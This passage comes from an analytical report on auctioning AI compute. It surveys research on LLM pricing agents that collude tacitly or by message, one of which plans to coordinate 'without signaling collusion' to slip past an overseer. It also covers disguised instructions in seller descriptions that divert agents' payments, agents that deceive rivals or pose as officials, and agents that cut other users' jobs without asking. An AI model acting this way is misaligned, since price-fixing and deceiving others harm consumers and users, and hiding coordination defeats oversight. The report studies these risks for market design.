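Mirror descent outperformed PPO in a harder test, in which eight agents searched four collections of documents and a ninth wrote the answer. Over five trials, the market answered 73 percent of questions correctly with mirror descent and 40 percent with PPO. PPO did worse because it compared the profit from each bid with the agent's past profits. As competition increased, an agent had to bid more to win and earned less each time, so even a sensible higher bid compared poorly with its earlier results. PPO then trained the agent to bid less, and it lost more auctions. A personal agent trained on its profits could also bid too little whenever computing power became scarcer.

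A single controller using the same language model as the market's agents answered 48 percent of the questions correctly. A controller with a much stronger model reached 79 percent, at ten times the market's cost. The market's advantage did not extend to questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. There, the market and the single controller were both right about 85 percent of the time, but the market cost about eight times as much. Nearly all of the market's cost came from a separate model that rated how relevant each agent was.

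### Collusion and coincidence

Gemp and colleagues leave collusion for future work. Collusion comes in two forms, and both are easy to confuse with agents merely behaving alike. Suppose Dana and Omar are each willing to pay 10 cents for a daily slot, but both bid 1 cent every day.

Suppose two users' agents both bid low for the same slot. If the agents exchanged messages and agreed to do this, the collusion is *explicit*. It is *tacit* if they agreed on nothing, but each bids low because it expects the other to retaliate against a higher bid. There is no collusion if both agents run on the same model and that model underestimates what the slot is worth. The provider sees the same bids in all three cases.

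An experimenter can tell the last two cases apart by changing one agent's bids and watching the other agent. A tacitly colluding agent will respond to a higher bid by raising its own bids, and may return to 1 cent once its rival does, while an agent with a mistaken estimate will keep bidding as before.

### Sellers that cannot communicate

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent could see past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself, but the agents couldn't communicate with each other. Each unit cost $1 to make. Competing firms would have charged $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products $1.92.

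The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two instructions, both of which told the agents to maximise long-run profit. Prices averaged $1.69 when the instruction added that lower prices usually increase sales. When it instead told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, prices were even higher and profits came close to those of a monopoly.

There is good evidence that this was tacit collusion. The agents tended to follow a rival's price cuts and increases with their own. When the researchers rewound finished markets and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. Another early experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), found that firms selling several goods divided the market between them without communicating.

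GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4, showed the same behaviour. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment 21 times with GPT-5.2, using the instruction that had led to the higher prices. The average price was $1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

DeepSeek-V3.1 colluded less when Garra (2026) ran the same two instructions 21 times each in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. The instruction to protect profits again led to higher prices, but prices exceeded the monopoly level in only 5 percent of those markets. With the reminder about lower prices, the average price was below the competitive level. Garra also tested three remedies. Warning the agents against collusion helped somewhat, and charging them expected damages for high prices brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding an active new competitor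 had the strongest effect.

The number of sellers also matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers with long-term goals charged 22 percent more than the competitive price, and three charged 36 percent more. The excess fell to 11 percent with four sellers and 3 percent with five. Some differences between two sellers also weakened collusion. The excess was 10 percent when one sought only immediate profit, and 7 percent when one had less information about its rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

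Four sellers can still sometimes keep prices high, however. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran 20 markets for each of 11 combinations of four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made, compared with 72 percent for four copies of a small Gemini model and 24 percent for four of a DeepSeek model. GPT-5 nano captured none, but its prices drifted above the monopoly level, so its customers did not benefit.

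Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with high prices and the others stayed just below them. Claude and DeepSeek each earned more than Gemini when they shared a market with it, because their lower prices attracted more customers.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Agents that saw every past price, including their rival's, and set a new price each period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and every so often chose a range of prices to draw from at random, moved towards the competitive price. The set-ups differ in several ways, so we cannot tell from this result which difference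 matters most.

### Sellers that can send messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers talk to one another. Five sellers and five buyers traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, except when the researchers were comparing models. The table gives average results with 95 percent intervals.

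| Condition | Trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| Sellers cannot send messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
| All sellers use GPT-4.1 | $91.44 (89.57–93.22) | $603 (474–746) |
| Three use GPT-4.1, two use Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 (87.82–90.97) | $638 (452–812) |
| All sellers use Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 (86.33–90.97) | $536 (463–613) |
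| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) |

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. A second model that rated their reasoning also found more attempts to coordinate. The effect on trade prices is less certain, because the intervals overlap between the ten sessions with messages and the ten sessions without them. Sellers that could send messages also appear to have sold fewer lots, because they had agreed on prices that few buyers would pay. Dividing the sellers' profit by their average margin suggests sales of roughly 43 lots per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150.

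The differences between models are also uncertain. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude sellers, which compromised more readily with buyers, but the intervals for their trade prices overlap. The mixed group made the highest average profit, though not by a clear margin.

The overseer read the sellers' messages and could limit them to five characters after a clear case of collusion. Prices fell, but some sellers kept trying to coordinate with arrows and other symbols. One GPT-4.1 seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

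Pressure from the chief executive had the largest effect on prices and cancelled out the overseer's effect. However, the executive told sellers that management tracked their average sale price and would shut down any agent with poor margins. A seller with those instructions has reason to refuse low-priced trades whatever its competitors do, so the higher prices aren't good evidence of collusion.

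The benchmark is also doubtful. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between the two values, as the competitive price. But with five buyers at $100 and five sellers at $80, supply equals demand at any price in between, so $96 is no less competitive than $90. Struski and colleagues add that language models may miss the competitive price even when they aren't colluding. The sellers' messages are therefore stronger evidence of collusion than their prices.

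### What competition law covers

Lee notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms may watch a competitor's prices and match them, provided each decides for itself. European Union law also prohibits "concerted practices", which can fall short of an agreement, but it too allows firms to adapt independently to their rivals. Two companies whose agents behaved like the agents in Fish and colleagues' study would probably not have broken either law, since neither company had agreed to anything or told its agent to collude.

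Recent American cases have concerned software that competitors share. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. But the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using landlords' current confidential data in this way. Keppo and colleagues think their finding about unequal information supports the government's theory in that case.

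California and New York have gone further. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy or coercing others into following the algorithm's prices. The term covers any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. The law also lets plaintiffs start a case with less detail than before. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 applies only to housing. It treats landlords as parties to an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly follow rent recommendations from software that combines several owners' data.

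These laws can apply to a supplier that links its customers' prices. They are poorly suited to cases where companies set up their agents separately and the agents learn from each other's public prices to keep their own high. Regulators may still be unsympathetic to companies that don't understand their own software. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the Department of Justice, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

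Tacit collusion is also hard to prove, because there may be no messages to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends requiring companies to inform the marketplace and withdraw their agents if the agents' reasoning reveals tacit collusion. As a fallback, the marketplace would monitor prices and automatically suspend agents whose prices rise together. This would also suspend the agents of honest sellers whose costs had all gone up.

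### When the agents are buyers

Most of these experiments involve a handful of sellers that meet the same rivals hundreds of times. An auction for computing power would have one seller and many buyers, who would gain by keeping bids low.

The closest experiment is a smaller one by Fish and colleagues, in which two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in 300 first-price auctions. Both agents valued the item equally. The researchers told the agents in 12 runs that lower bids mean lower payments, and in another 12 that higher bids win more often. The average price was about 77% of the item's value with the first instruction and 99% with the second. Agents given the first instruction kept prices down without communicating, whereas the simpler learning agents that Kolumbus and Nisan studied drove first-price bids up to the losing bidder's full value for the item.

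Two bidders can do this because each has a large effect on the price. In a large market, a small group that bids low mostly hurts itself. In the earlier example, 1,000 users with values spread evenly between 0 and 12 cents compete for 500 slots. If everyone bids honestly and all winners pay the highest losing bid, the price is about 6 cents and the average user gains 1.5 cents. The table shows what happens if some users halve their bids.

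| Users who halve their bids | Price | Average gain for those users | Average gain for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | – | 1.50 |
| 10 | 5.94 | 0.06 | 1.53 |
| 600 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.84 |

If ten users collude to bid low, they barely lower the price and lose nearly all their slots. If 600 do, they end up 50% better off, but users who keep bidding honestly gain even more. Each member then has a reason to leave, so a cartel of that size would normally break up. It could survive if one company supplied all 600 agents and set their bids. American law applies to buyers' cartels as well as sellers', but the computing provider would first have to notice the collusion. Agents that pace their spending also lower their bids when budgets are tight, so a low bid multiplier alone does not show collusion.

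Publishing everyone's bids would make it easier to check the provider's honesty, but it could also help buyers collude, since they could immediately see who had stopped colluding. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell closer to the competitive level when one agent had less information about its rival's past prices. Letting an auditor, but not other users, see the bids would reduce this risk.

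A model's supplier could also influence the price without changing any bids, for example by timing the agents' requests. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) points out that agents built on a shared model can coordinate without communicating, and that the model's supplier may be the one who profits. Suppose two agents compete for one slot per round in a second-price auction, and each has an urgent request worth 8 cents in half the rounds and a routine one worth 2 cents in the rest. If the urgent requests arrive at random, the price averages 3.5 cents. A supplier acting for the users could make the agents take turns with their urgent requests, which would hold the price at 2 cents. If the supplier also sold the computing power, it could make the urgent requests coincide and raise the average to 5 cents.

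In all three cases, each agent bids truthfully, offering 8 cents half the time and 2 cents the other half. An investigator who examined each agent's bids separately would find nothing wrong, and would have to compare the two agents' bids round by round.

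## Manipulation and failures when many agents share one resource

VCG payments remove any reason to lie about a value, but the proof assumes that each user bids under one name and does not alter the wording of the requests. A user with nobody to collude with can break the first assumption by opening a second account and coordinating bids between the two. Agents can also lose money because someone misleads them, or because many honest agents interfere with one another.

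### Bidding under several names

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) shows that one person can manipulate VCG payments by bidding under several identities. Its example has two items, which could be two slots on a chip. Dana would pay 7 cents for either slot and 14 for both. Omar's job needs both slots, so he would pay 12 cents for the pair and nothing for just one.

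If Dana bids honestly, she wins both slots and pays 12 cents, which is what Omar loses by not getting them. If she poses as two people who each want one slot for 7 cents, she still wins both but pays only 5 cents for each, or 10 in total. Each identity pays 5 cents because, without it, Omar would win both slots, worth 12 cents to him, and the other identity would lose a slot worth 7.

Dana can also use false names to win slots that Omar values more. If each slot is worth only 5 cents to her, honest bidding gives Omar the pair, which he values at 12 cents. But if she bids 13 cents under each name, either bid alone would beat Omar's. Neither name changes the outcome for anyone else, so neither pays. Welfare drops from 12 cents to 10, and the provider earns nothing.

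The trick depends on Omar wanting the slots only as a pair. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that bidders never gain by using false names if the other bidders, taken together, gain less from an extra item the more they already have. An auction of identical chip hours meets this condition when each extra hour is worth no more to a buyer than the last. Auctions that accept bids on packages often don't meet it, and Yokoo and colleagues proved that no such auction can be immune to false names and still always choose the best allocation. According to a result cited in *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019), an auction of *m* items that is immune to false names can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible welfare, which is about 18 percent for ten items.

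The inference auction sells places in a queue, but shared openings link requests much as Omar's job links the two slots. In the earlier example with four requests, suppose Dana owns both B1 and B2, worth 7 and 6 cents. The table, which is invented for this report like the original example, shows three ways she could bid. In each case, the B requests go first and are together worth 11 cents to her.

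| How Dana bids | Total payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One account, bids of 7 and 6 | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| Two accounts, bids of 7 and 6 | 9.33 | 1.67 |
| Two accounts, bids of 14 and 13 | 4.33 | 6.67 |

Splitting her honest bids costs her money, because one of her accounts pays for overtaking the other. With the higher bids, the B branch would go first even if either account bid zero, so neither account pays for delaying the A requests, although their combined bids do delay them.

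This is risky because Dana has to guess what the others will bid. If A1 bid 22 cents instead of 10, her two accounts would pay 18.33 cents for service worth 11 cents. If she had bid honestly from one account, she would have come after the A requests, paid nothing and gained 2.33 cents.

Yokoo and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to identify everyone who bids over the internet. A provider that bills a payment card for each account can identify bidders more easily, but it can't stop two friends with real accounts from using the same bids. Harris and colleagues do not discuss false names and leave the design of a collusion-proof auction to future work.

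### Rewriting a prompt to leave its group

Harris and colleagues also take the prompts as given, which leaves room for a user to gain by changing the request itself.

In the four-request example, A1 bid the most but came third because it shared an article with A2. Adding one word to the start of A1's prompt separates the two, since only prompts with identical openings can share stored work. A1 then has its own branch with an average bid of 10 cents, and the order becomes A1, B1, B2, A2. First place is worth 10 cents to A1's user, who pays 5 cents and so gains 5 cents instead of 2.67.

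The table shows what happens to everyone. The times are for a machine that takes 10 seconds to process an article and 1 second to answer a question, and can hold only one article in memory.

| Request | Gain before | Gain after | Answer ready before | Answer ready after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.67 | 5.00 | 23 s | 11 s |
| B1 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 11 s | 22 s |
| B2 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 12 s | 23 s |
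| A2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24 s | 34 s |

By the auction's accounting, no user is worse off. The B users fall one place, but they save more on their bills than that place is worth to them because they no longer pay for delaying A1. Only the provider loses, as its revenue falls from 10 cents to 7. However, everyone except A1 waits about 10 seconds longer because the machine has to process the A article twice. The auction charges A1 for the places that others lose in the queue but not for the extra processing.

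If many users did this, the cache would be of little use. In Harris and colleagues' experiments with batches of 256 requests, the server took about 330 seconds to clear the queue when three quarters of the requests belonged to groups with long shared openings, and about 560 seconds when the requests had almost nothing in common.

The discount for cached input gives users some reason to keep a shared opening in their prompts. But at Muse Ember's price of 10 cents per million input tokens, a 4,000-token article costs only 0.04 cents, so A1's user would give up the discount to gain another 2.33 cents. A surcharge for uncached text that rose with the length of the queue would be a better deterrent. Nobody seems to have tested one, though, and it would also penalize users whose prompts are unusual for honest reasons.

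### Agents that others mislead

A personal agent reads websites, offers and messages from other agents, and the people behind them may want it to spend more or to spend elsewhere. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated market built by researchers at Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses, which had their own agents. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay. The customer gained nothing unless the purchase met every requirement, and a higher price reduced the gain.

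When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

When three identical businesses made offers, the agents also chose the first to arrive in 60 to 100 percent of cases and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10- to 30-fold, so a business would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices.

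The researchers then let businesses put dishonest text in their descriptions, including false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the disguised instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were easy to mislead, and the disguised instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

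These models are more than a year old, and resistance to manipulation clearly varies with the model. The preference for early options has lasted longer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how large a price premium a marketing phrase can offset, still found that AI shoppers strongly favoured the option listed first. Sellers may also manipulate buyers without intending to. *Toolflation* (2026) reports that agents selling software tools began tailoring their descriptions to the agents that read them, which distorted the buyers' choice of tools.

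In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), agents could talk before a first-price auction. Some proposed that both sides bid low, but then bid higher than they had implied. Others posed as an official and told the rival what to bid.

A sealed auction with a fixed closing time removes the advantage of answering first, and false promises can't directly affect a pacing bidder because it reads no messages. The weak point is the language model that supplies the values. If a shop falsely tells Dana's agent that a fare will expire in two minutes, the agent may value its next search at 20 cents instead of 2. The bidder will then use that inflated value, though neither the shop nor the provider has broken a rule of the auction. A cap on each kind of request would limit the damage, provided that outside text can't change how a request is classified.

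### When each user has an agent

Some failures happen even when no agent cheats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into three categories based on the agents' goals: *miscoordination*, in which agents with compatible goals fail to act together; *conflict*, in which agents with different goals harm one another; and *collusion*.

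Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found both miscoordination and conflict in *Worse Together*, which compares two ways of serving a group of people who share something scarce. Either one agent served everybody, or each person had an agent. The study covers 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
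- Four programmers want their code merged before a deadline, but there is time to test only some of it.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move other patients to fit them in.
- A group places a joint food order or books a trip together, and one member has a particular request.

The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible outcome in three of the settings. The separate agents could send each other messages.

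| Setting | Claude Opus 5, one agent | Claude Opus 5, separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent | Claude Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code merging | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, a single agent honoured the member's request about twice as often as separate agents did. GPT-5.6-sol showed the same pattern as Claude. At the clinic, when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded with 93 percent of patients as a single agent and 57 percent as separate agents.

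The token budget is the closest of the four to an auction for computing power. In one scenario, jobs that needed 288 million tokens competed for 100 million. Without messages, separate agents achieved only 7 percent of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5. Many agents never acted. As the group grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Other agents used tokens on jobs they did not finish. The GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session, while Opus 5 never did. Sessions with such interference usually scored higher, even though some people's jobs were lost.

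Agents in the other settings failed for different reasons. The clinic's agents often had all the facts they needed but offered a later date or a place on the waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. In the group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed before the request entered its context.

Paliskara and colleagues tested a remedy for each setting:

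- For the token budget, they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Groups with a lead did better at every size, and when the researchers told it to rank jobs by value, groups of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent.
- For code merging, they told everyone the order of priority and had the lead drop the last item, which raised the result to 97 percent.
- At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking raised the separate agents' success to 95 percent with Opus 5 and 92 percent with Sonnet 5, well above the single agent.
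- For group orders, they blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73 percent of failed Opus 5 sessions, compared with 46 percent when the researchers merely ran them again. Letting only a lead place the order did hardly better than running them again.

The single agent is a demanding standard because it saw everyone's requests in one place, and competing firms wouldn't share that much. The remedies are more informative because they show that the separate agents could do the work once someone had settled the priorities or the procedure.

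Handing decisions to software can help a group cooperate. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), people had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. About 87 percent of groups succeeded when members picked or adjusted a simple program to play for them, a higher share than when they played themselves. But those people chose a fixed rule in advance, and most said they wanted the group to succeed, whereas an agent that bids for computing power has instructions to look after one user.

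### When agents choose alike

Agents that run on the same model may also interpret the same news in the same way. Suppose 1,000 users each have work that can run at either 2 or 3 in the morning, and each hour has 500 slots. The values users place on a slot are spread evenly between 0 and 12 cents. If half of the agents choose each hour, everyone gets a slot and the price is zero. If 960 choose 2 o'clock, the price for that hour rises to 5.75 cents and 460 slots at 3 o'clock go unused. Welfare falls by 22 percent, and any user in the busy hour could have had a free slot by waiting.

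Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) produced this kind of split in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads every day. Each road took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, depending on the share of agents that used it, so the journey took 60 minutes when the agents divided evenly. The table shows how the average journey time changed with the message sent to all the agents.

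| Daily message | Average journey | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes | Many switched together, but less so over time |
| Which road was emptier yesterday | 64 minutes | They split almost evenly |
| The same, with a warning that others might switch to it | 95 minutes | About 96 percent stayed on the crowded road |

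With the warning, each agent avoided the empty road because it expected the others to take it. An agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but few did, even after 100 rounds. Claude Haiku and Gemini also shifted towards the crowded road but didn't get stuck there. Groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so the popular agent's habits gave its own users longer trips.

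A better model does not necessarily escape this. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) studied the *minority game*, in which an odd number of players choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. Suppose ordinary agents pick a predictable side with probability ½ + *ε*, and agents with a better model pick the opposite side with probability *q*. If the better agents all follow this rule, they win on average only while their share of the players is below

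*f*\* = 2*ε*/(2*ε* + 2*q* − 1).

With probabilities of 60 and 80 percent, the limit is a quarter of the players. Above that share, the better agents themselves form the crowd and do worse than the others. A small trial with 11 players roughly matched this. A single agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight and uncertain advantage over agents on a cheaper Gemini model. The advantage disappeared when two or three agents ran on Pro, and when six did, they performed worse than the rest.

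Using models from different companies may not keep agents from acting alike or overloading a shared resource. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable trading models from different companies acted more alike than two weak ones from the same company. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that a mixture of models helped only when the resource was plentiful, and made overload worse when it was scarce, which is when an auction for computing power is meant to be used.

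Random choice is more promising. In the road game, independent coin flips would bring the average journey to 60.8 minutes, shorter than with any of the messages. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number to use as it liked, but the agents seldom acted on it, and the better model did not regain its advantage. The program around the model should therefore make the random choice itself. Ezaki and colleagues also tested warning only some of the agents. In groups of 20, warning 5 agents reduced the average journey from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all of them raised it to 95.

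Users don't have to guess which hour will be less busy if they can bid for either one in a single auction. With 1,000 requests for 1,000 slots, the provider can see that they all fit and spread them across the two hours. Publishing yesterday's prices instead works less well. When Ezaki and colleagues added the previous day's travel times to a message telling agents about the emptier road, the agents began switching back and forth between the two roads, and the average journey rose from 64 minutes to 80.

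### What a price solves and what it makes worse

Charging for computing power should help most with failures like the one Paliskara and colleagues saw with the token budget, where nobody paid for tokens and no agent took charge of ranking the jobs. In an auction, the bids rank the jobs, and an agent with unimportant work has a reason to hold back. An agent also cannot stop a job that another user has paid for, and a simple bidding program would not fall silent in a large group. But each agent would have to turn "the results are due on Friday" into a number, which the agents in the experiment never had to do.

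A price would not help in the clinic, where agents were too reluctant to move other patients, or in the group order, where an agent acted before reading its messages.

Bidding also creates some of the problems in this section. In a plain first-come queue, neither inflated bids from a second account nor a reworded prompt would move a request forward, although a second account does get around a quota. Bidding also makes shared mistakes costly. In the earlier example, 1,000 users compete for 500 slots at a price of 6 cents. If a false alarm leads every agent to overvalue speed by half, the same 500 users win, but the price rises to 9 cents. Half of the winners then pay more than their slot is worth to them, and the winners as a group gain nothing. The same false alarm would change nothing in a queue without prices. If the agents had made independent mistakes, many of the errors would have cancelled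 out and the price would have moved much less.

Budget renewals can also coincide. If most subscriptions renewed on the first of the month, all the pacing bidders would start bidding their full values again at once, and the price would tend to jump that day and fall later, even with steady demand. Providers could stagger the renewal dates or let each bidder start from last month's multiplier.

Most experience with programs that react to one another comes from financial markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices, as a warning for markets run by AI agents. They suggest giving agents their own currency so that a crash would not spread to the rest of the economy. That would protect people's savings, but earlier computing markets with artificial money suffered from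 hoarding and inflation.

Stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when prices move too far, and *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, lists them among the safeguards for markets with AI traders. A provider of computing power could cap the price instead, since a halt would leave its chips idle. If the cap were 10 cents, the provider would serve everyone who bid that much in order of arrival. The cap would limit what a false alarm could cost, but in a real emergency, a user willing to pay a dollar would wait in the same line as those willing to pay only 10 cents.

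## Whether compute should go to those who pay most

If one person would pay a dollar and another would pay 10 cents, the person offering a dollar has a better claim to go first only if their request is more important. Zuckerberg assumes it is when he promises that an auction will direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable.

### Whether the highest bids mark the most important uses

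The promise assumes that bids reflect what requests are worth to the people who make them, and that a cent is worth the same to everyone. A truthful auction is meant to ensure the first, although overconfident agents and false accounts can undermine it. No price rule can ensure the second. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, point out that VCG payments depend on this second assumption.

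Suppose Dana earns a tenth of what Omar earns. She wants her agent to check whether her son's new medicine is safe with his old one, and would pay 10 cents to have the answer sooner. Omar wants the next scene of a computer game sooner and would pay 30 cents. Omar's request goes first, and welfare measured by willingness to pay is 30 cents instead of 10. Economists often assume that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount to their well-being, which makes a cent matter ten times as much to Dana as to Omar. Under that assumption, her 10 cents are equivalent to a dollar of his, so the less important request went first. Omar pays 10 cents for going first, but the provider gets the money and Dana gets nothing for waiting.

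How often the highest bids come from the users with the greatest need depends on whether users differ more in need or in income. Suppose four users compete for two slots, and we could measure how much each request matters.

| Request | Importance | Bid if rich users pay twice as much for the same importance | Bid if they pay ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor user, important request | 10 | 10 | 10 |
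| Poor user, minor request | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rich user, important request | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Rich user, minor request | 2 | 4 | 20 |

When rich users pay twice as much, the two important requests win. When they pay ten times as much, rich users win both slots, and the total importance of the winning requests is 12, the same as the average from drawing lots.

Economists have known since a 1977 article by Martin Weitzman that departing from the market's allocation can help with redistribution (*Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution*, 2026). In more recent theory, the best system may include rationing when money matters more to some people than to others (surveyed in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, 2026).

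For a single urgent question, the problem is probably small. Almost anyone could afford a dollar to outbid a computer game, and Dana would surely do so if her son were in danger. The problem is more serious for work that never stops, such as an agent that watches for new trials of a drug. If the agent makes 5,000 requests a week, bidding one cent more on each could cost her up to $50 a week.

### Whether users would pay the lowest price

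The promise of "the lowest price possible" is defensible in the sense that, at any lower price, more people would want slots than could get them. In the earlier example, 1,000 users with values spread evenly between 0 and 12 cents compete for 500 slots, so the price is about 6 cents.

But VCG payments also earn the provider the most of any truthful, voluntary auction that serves users in the efficient order, as Harris and colleagues noted of their own design. A provider that wanted to charge less could keep the same order and refund some of the money, as long as nobody's refund depended on their own bid. Suppose Dana, Omar and Cleo bid 10, 6 and 2 cents for one slot. Dana wins and pays 6 cents. The provider refunds each of them a third of what a second-price auction between the other two would have raised. Dana and Omar get 0.67 cents each, Cleo gets 2 cents, and the provider keeps 2.67 cents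 instead of 6. Bidding truthfully is still best for all three. But Cleo gets money for losing, which would tempt people to open accounts just to collect refunds.

The provider also decides how much capacity to sell. If it has 900 slots for the 1,000 users and sells them all, the price is 1.2 cents and revenue is $10.80. If it switches off 400 of them, the price rises to 6 cents and revenue to $30, while welfare falls by 24 percent. A reserve price of 6 cents would have the same effect with every machine switched on. (A reserve that only covers the cost of electricity does no harm, since serving someone who values a slot at less than it costs to run is a waste.)

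Meta could hold capacity back from the auction without it looking like sabotage, because it also needs chips to train its models and run its other products, and it will decide how many are left for the auction. Zuckerberg promises only that a "significant majority" of compute will go towards people's own goals.

### The critics

Daly (2026), in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, objects that an auction gives compute to whoever pays the clearing price, regardless of what people collectively value. He argues that if intelligence stays scarce enough to auction, the wealthy will get more of it, and if it becomes abundant, "there's nothing left to auction". But compute can be abundant at night and scarce on a Monday morning, so there can still be something to auction at busy hours. Daly is right that the wealthy will get more compute in those hours. He adds that the bidders will include employers,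 who have far more capital than their workers and could use the compute to replace them.

Frazier (2026), in *Manifesto Destiny*, is more sympathetic to Zuckerberg but has a similar doubt. Zuckerberg expects inventing things to be worth more than automating existing jobs, so inventors would win the auction. But Frazier notes that investors are investing heavily in agents that could take over work for which employers now pay $1.4 trillion a year.

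Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* accepts that an auction may allocate scarce capacity efficiently, but predicts that it will shut out public-interest users. A company training an advertising system could outbid a researcher who studies a rare disease. The objection holds even if everyone has the same income. Suppose 5,000 people have the disease and the research is worth $2 to each of them, or $10,000 in total. If the researcher's grant allows a bid of only $500, an advertiser who expects to make $800 can win. The patients don't bid, so their benefit affects the result only if someone pays on their behalf.

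Serious Insights also describes a hypothetical case in which a large law firm has a more capable agent than the person it faces in court has. High bids are a poor guide to what people value collectively in that case, because much of one side's gain from a better agent is the other side's loss.

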